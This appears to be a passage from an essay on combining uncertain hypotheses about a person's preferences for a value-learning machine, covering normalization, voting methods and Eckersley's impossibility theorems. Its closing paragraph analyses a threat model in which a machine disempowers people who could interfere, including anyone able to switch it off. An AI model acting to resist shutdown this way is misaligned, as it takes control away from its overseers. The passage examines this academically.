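Philosophers have met this problem in work on moral uncertainty, where the hypotheses are moral theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord consider someone who is unsure whether to maximise people's total or average welfare. If the theories have equal stakes in a world with one person, the total theory has far higher stakes in a world of billions and nearly always determines the choice there, even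 if its probability is low. If they have equal stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory dominates instead.

An anchor can also give a very improbable theory enormous influence. In another of their examples, someone assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life has the same value under this theory as under a more ordinary one, the person should refuse to lie even to save billions of lives.

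Anchoring works best when the hypotheses differ about only one preference. If a dessert were worth exactly twice as much as a faster delivery under both hypotheses, either anchor would give the same result. It would also be reasonable to assume that these small pleasures matter equally to the person under both hypotheses. There is less reason to assume that they matter equally to two strangers.

### Units from noisy choices

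The machine could also use the Bradley-Terry formula to infer the units from how consistently the person chooses. If it has often seen the person choose between two outcomes, every hypothesis that fits the data must put the same utility gap between them, measured in units of noise. We don't have to choose an anchor, because all such pairs serve as anchors.

This assumes that the noise is the same under each hypothesis, which is more plausible for one person than for several but can still be false. Noise may reflect how hard two options are to compare rather than how little is at stake. Someone might waver for weeks between two careers but always pick tea over coffee. And if the person never chooses meat, no finite utility gap fits the choices perfectly, so a firm habit can look like an unlimited concern.

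### Giving every hypothesis the same spread

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord scale moral theories so that each theory's values for the options have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. They think this method is also relevant to comparing people's utilities. The familiar scale from 0 to 1 instead gives every theory the same range.

Suppose the menu has ten meals, five with meat and five without. Under the vegetarian hypothesis, the meals without meat get 1 and the others get 0. Under the taste hypothesis, the steak gets 1, one awful meal gets 0 and the rest, including the curry, get 0.5. Both hypotheses have the same range, but the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.5 under the vegetarian hypothesis and about 0.22 under the taste hypothesis. Equalising the variance means dividing each hypothesis's utilities by their standard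 deviation. The table shows the gap between the curry and the steak under each hypothesis, multiplied by the hypothesis's probability.

| Method | Weighted gap in favour of the curry | Weighted gap in favour of the steak | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.6 | 0.2 | Curry |
| Equal variance, ten meals | 1.2 | 0.89 | Curry |
| Equal variance, twenty meals | 1.2 | 1.26 | Steak |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a more extreme case against equal ranges. Sophie gives a probability of 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from a minimum of ten billion lives of agony to a maximum of ten billion happy ones. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as the worst possible outcome is under utilitarianism, so she shouldn't lie.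 Equal ranges give an absolutist theory more influence because it puts nearly every option at one end of its scale or the other.

They offer two arguments for equal variance. One treats a theory's list of values as a point in space and measures its distance from the nearest list that gives every option the same value. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on the choice, so theories at equal distances from such a list have equal influence in one sense. With straight-line distance and equally weighted options, making these distances equal gives the theories equal variance. Measuring distance by only the largest difference between the lists on any one option gives them equal ranges instead.

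The other argument is about what happens when one theory's probability rises slightly and nothing is known about the probabilities of the others. The final choice becomes a little better by that theory's standards. Equal variance is the only method under which this improvement, measured in the method's own units, is the same for every theory.

They also discuss the objection that "one cannot be unfair to a theory". The objection seems stronger when the hypotheses concern one person's tastes. The person might be easy-going about food under one hypothesis and very fussy under another. Equal variance gives both hypotheses the same stakes, although the easy-going person would hardly mind a bad dinner. Equal influence is a reasonable default if nothing is known about the stakes, but it isn't evidence about them.

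The table's last row shows another difficulty. Adding ten meals that all get 0.5 under the taste hypothesis, five with meat and five without, halves the variance under that hypothesis and changes the meal ordered from curry to steak. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore reject setting the units separately for each choice. They show that doing so can also lead to cycles across different sets of options. They would set the units once, across all the choices that might arise, weighted by the decision-maker's initial probability of facing each. A developer who specified these probabilities for a machine would in effect be choosing the weights.

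According to *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, combining the hypotheses in stages should also give the same result as combining them all at once. Equal variance fails this condition for the same reason that relative utilitarianism failed Mori's condition on voting districts. If we first combine the vegetarian hypothesis with one under which the person doesn't care what they eat, rescaling the result gives the vegetarian hypothesis the combined probability of both.

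Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, was less optimistic. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that their search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

### Treating hypotheses as voters

MacAskill has also proposed a method that uses only the order in which each moral theory ranks the options. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he explains that this method is a Borda count. It treats each theory as a voter and weights its vote by the theory's probability.

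Rankings have no units, so using them removes the original problem. But Arrow's theorem then applies again, and the Borda count fails IIA. With only the curry and the steak on the menu, the curry wins. If the restaurant replaces the steak with a small tender one and a large tough one, and the small steak is better than the large one under both hypotheses, the small steak wins. Adding a slightly worse paraphrase in RLHF likewise changed which output got the highest reward.

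MacAskill's remedy is to give each option a size, so that dividing an option doesn't increase its influence. Like the similar remedy for reward models, it doesn't help here. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) doubts that there is any natural way to assign the sizes without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation.

Tarsney prefers a method based on pairwise votes, which rejects an option only if another defeats it in a particularly strong sense. But if the vegetarian hypothesis has probability 0.6 and the taste hypothesis 0.4, the vegetarian hypothesis wins every pairwise vote. The machine then follows the vegetarian hypothesis whatever the person would prefer under the taste hypothesis, so the vegetarian hypothesis is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

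A dictator is less objectionable here than in a group, because following one hypothesis doesn't ignore anybody. The remaining objection is that it can be a poor gamble in practice. For example, the machine gambles poorly by serving the curry if the person would only slightly prefer it under the vegetarian hypothesis, but would rather go hungry than eat it under the taste hypothesis.

Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) calls combining moral theories a tougher problem than Arrow's, because the theories share no common understanding of "points". That is a fair description of the problem with units. But when the hypotheses all concern one person's existing preferences, the problem is in some ways easier than combining the preferences of different voters. At most one hypothesis is exactly right, and evidence can rule out the others, whereas learning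 more about voters doesn't remove any of them from the group. The person can also help set the weights. For example, someone unsure how much they will mind eating meat can still judge that violating a principle they turn out to hold would be worse than missing a good steak.

### Conflict within one person

Sometimes no evidence can settle the matter, because the person cares about both meat and taste. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, traces the analogy between individual and group decisions back to Plato, who compared the soul to a state. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause connected this analogy with Arrow's theorem in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust and the individual decision-taker. On this view, each of a person's values corresponds to a voter, as in May's account of circular preferences.

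Arrow's conditions would then make one value a dictator. The result can be stronger if some values leave options unranked. Constanze Binder showed in *Plural identities and preference formation* that, under slightly modified conditions, if the dominant value doesn't rank two options, the person doesn't either, however the other values rank them.

But Hurley's objection to treating moral criteria as voters applies here too, and Morreau (2015) makes a similar point about criteria for choosing between scientific theories in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*. The amount of meat in a dish is fixed, so the person doesn't need a rule for a case in which the same steak contains less meat than the same curry.

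According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Parks proved a version of Arrow's theorem for a single list of rankings in 1976, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently. These versions replace IIA with a neutrality condition, which requires two pairs of options to get the same treatment whenever they have the same pattern of rankings. Suppose the curry is better than the steak on meat but worse on taste, and the salad compares with the burger in the same way. A person who prefers the curry to the steak must then prefer the salad to the burger, even if the steak is only slightly tastier than the curry and the burger is far tastier than the salad. A person who can weigh one of their values against another has no reason to accept neutrality.

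A person's choices also reveal how they weigh their values. If someone who cares about both meat and taste is indifferent between the curry and the steak, the two values have equal weight in that choice. When a machine has two hypotheses about what a person values and only one can be true, the person's preferences contain no such trade-off, because under each hypothesis they care about only one of the two.

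### Refusing to settle on one utility function

Some people may be unable to say how they would trade one value against another. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't use a single utility function. He relies mainly on theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population in which everyone has an excellent life.

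1. Make everyone slightly better off and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse.
2. Replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone has an equal and very low, but positive, level of welfare. If step 1 added enough people at a still lower level, the result is at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly better off, but still at a very low level. The result is better.
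4. The original population is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low welfare, including the one in step 3.

Each judgement has some appeal, but together they form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four. A system that learns its utility function from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because any utility function produces a complete and transitive ranking.

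Eckersley proposes two alternatives. A machine could leave some pairs of options unranked. It must then leave open at least two of the four comparisons in the cycle, because any three imply the reverse of the fourth. Or the machine could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/n or more. The three rankings in Condorcet's cycle reach this limit if each has probability one third, because "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" then each fail with probability one third.

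Eckersley suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, on the grounds that the theorem depends on people's preferences being incomparable and on the need to avoid giving them an incentive to lie. But a machine that knows people only through their choices can't compare their utilities either. And none of Arrow's conditions is about lying; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strategic voting played no part in his presentation of the theorem.

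Uncertainty about the right ranking also doesn't rule out a single utility function. A machine that averages over its hypotheses is maximising one, though the function changes as the machine learns. To avoid maximising a single function, Eckersley suggests other decision rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. But this rule ignores how much is at stake under each ranking, and it can produce a cycle of choices. If the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle are equally likely, a has a two-thirds chance of being better than b, b than c, and c than a. If people offered the machine one exchange at a time, it could swap b for a, a for c, and c for b, ending with the option it started with.

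Leaving options unranked causes difficulties too. Suppose a machine can't rank the curry against either the steak alone or the steak with a free drink. It might exchange the steak and drink for the curry, and then the curry for the steak alone, losing the drink and gaining nothing. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up, but then its choices depend on its history as well as its preferences. Eckersley lists several ways a machine could respond when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking for supervision and choosing at random, but he admits that none is ideal.

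He also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful machines safer. On his account, a machine that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while a machine with uncertain goals will try to disempower only people who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim, and the exception could be large. Anyone who can switch the machine off threatens nearly every objective it might have, so it could have a reason to stop them under almost any utility function it considers possible.
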